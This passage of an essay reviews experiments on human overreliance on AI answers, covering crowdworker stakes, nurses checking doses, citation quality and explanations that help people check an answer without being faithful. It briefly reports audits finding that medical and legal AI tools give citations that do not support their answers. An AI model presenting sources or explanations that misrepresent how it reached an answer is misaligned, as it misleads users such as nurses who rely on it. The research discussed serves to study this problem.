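Apart from these doctors, the participants in the experiments from Si and colleagues onwards were mostly crowdworkers, who lose little by accepting a false claim about Brazil. A nurse has much more reason to check a dose. The maze study with bonuses suggests that higher stakes would reduce overreliance, but it compared one cent with 50 cents, and a nurse has less time to check when other patients are waiting.

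Researchers had usually prepared the answers in advance, so people could not ask the system a follow-up question. Kim and colleagues let participants write one, but Theta never replied. Mistakes were also far more common than they should be in any system a hospital buys. Theta was wrong half the time, which may make people suspicious, whereas a nurse who has seen 200 correct doses in a row may stop checking.

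The sources in these experiments were better than many people see in practice. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant pages, and Warren and colleagues told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Audits of medical and legal tools, however, have found many citations that don't support the answer. Opening a misleading source could make a person more confident in a mistake, but none of these experiments tested that. Warren and colleagues hid the names of their sources, and some participants then judged reliability by whether a document contained statistics, which is a poor guide.

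### Useful explanations that are not faithful

Vasconcelos and colleagues generated the maze paths themselves, including the blue path that eliminated overreliance, and no AI was involved. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, a random procedure chose the diagnoses, and GPT-4o wrote the reasons that helped participants. In *QED* (2020), people judged 50 right and 50 wrong answers from a real reading comprehension model, but the researchers added the explanations by hand to imitate a model that reasons in steps. An explanation can evidently help people check an answer without being faithful, as long as it gives them something they can compare with the maze, the patient or the text.

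A faithful explanation may not help with that check. It would matter more to the pharmacist choosing a system or the applicant the council refused, but experiments that count accepted answers don't measure whether it would help them.

People easily assume that an explanation is faithful. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them took its explanations as at least partly faithful accounts of how it reached its answers. One person considered a citation an explanation because it implied that the information came from that source. A designer could label a displayed sentence "Evidence to check" instead of "Why the system chose this answer". The first label would be accurate even if the system never used the sentence, but designers would still have to test whether nurses notice the difference.
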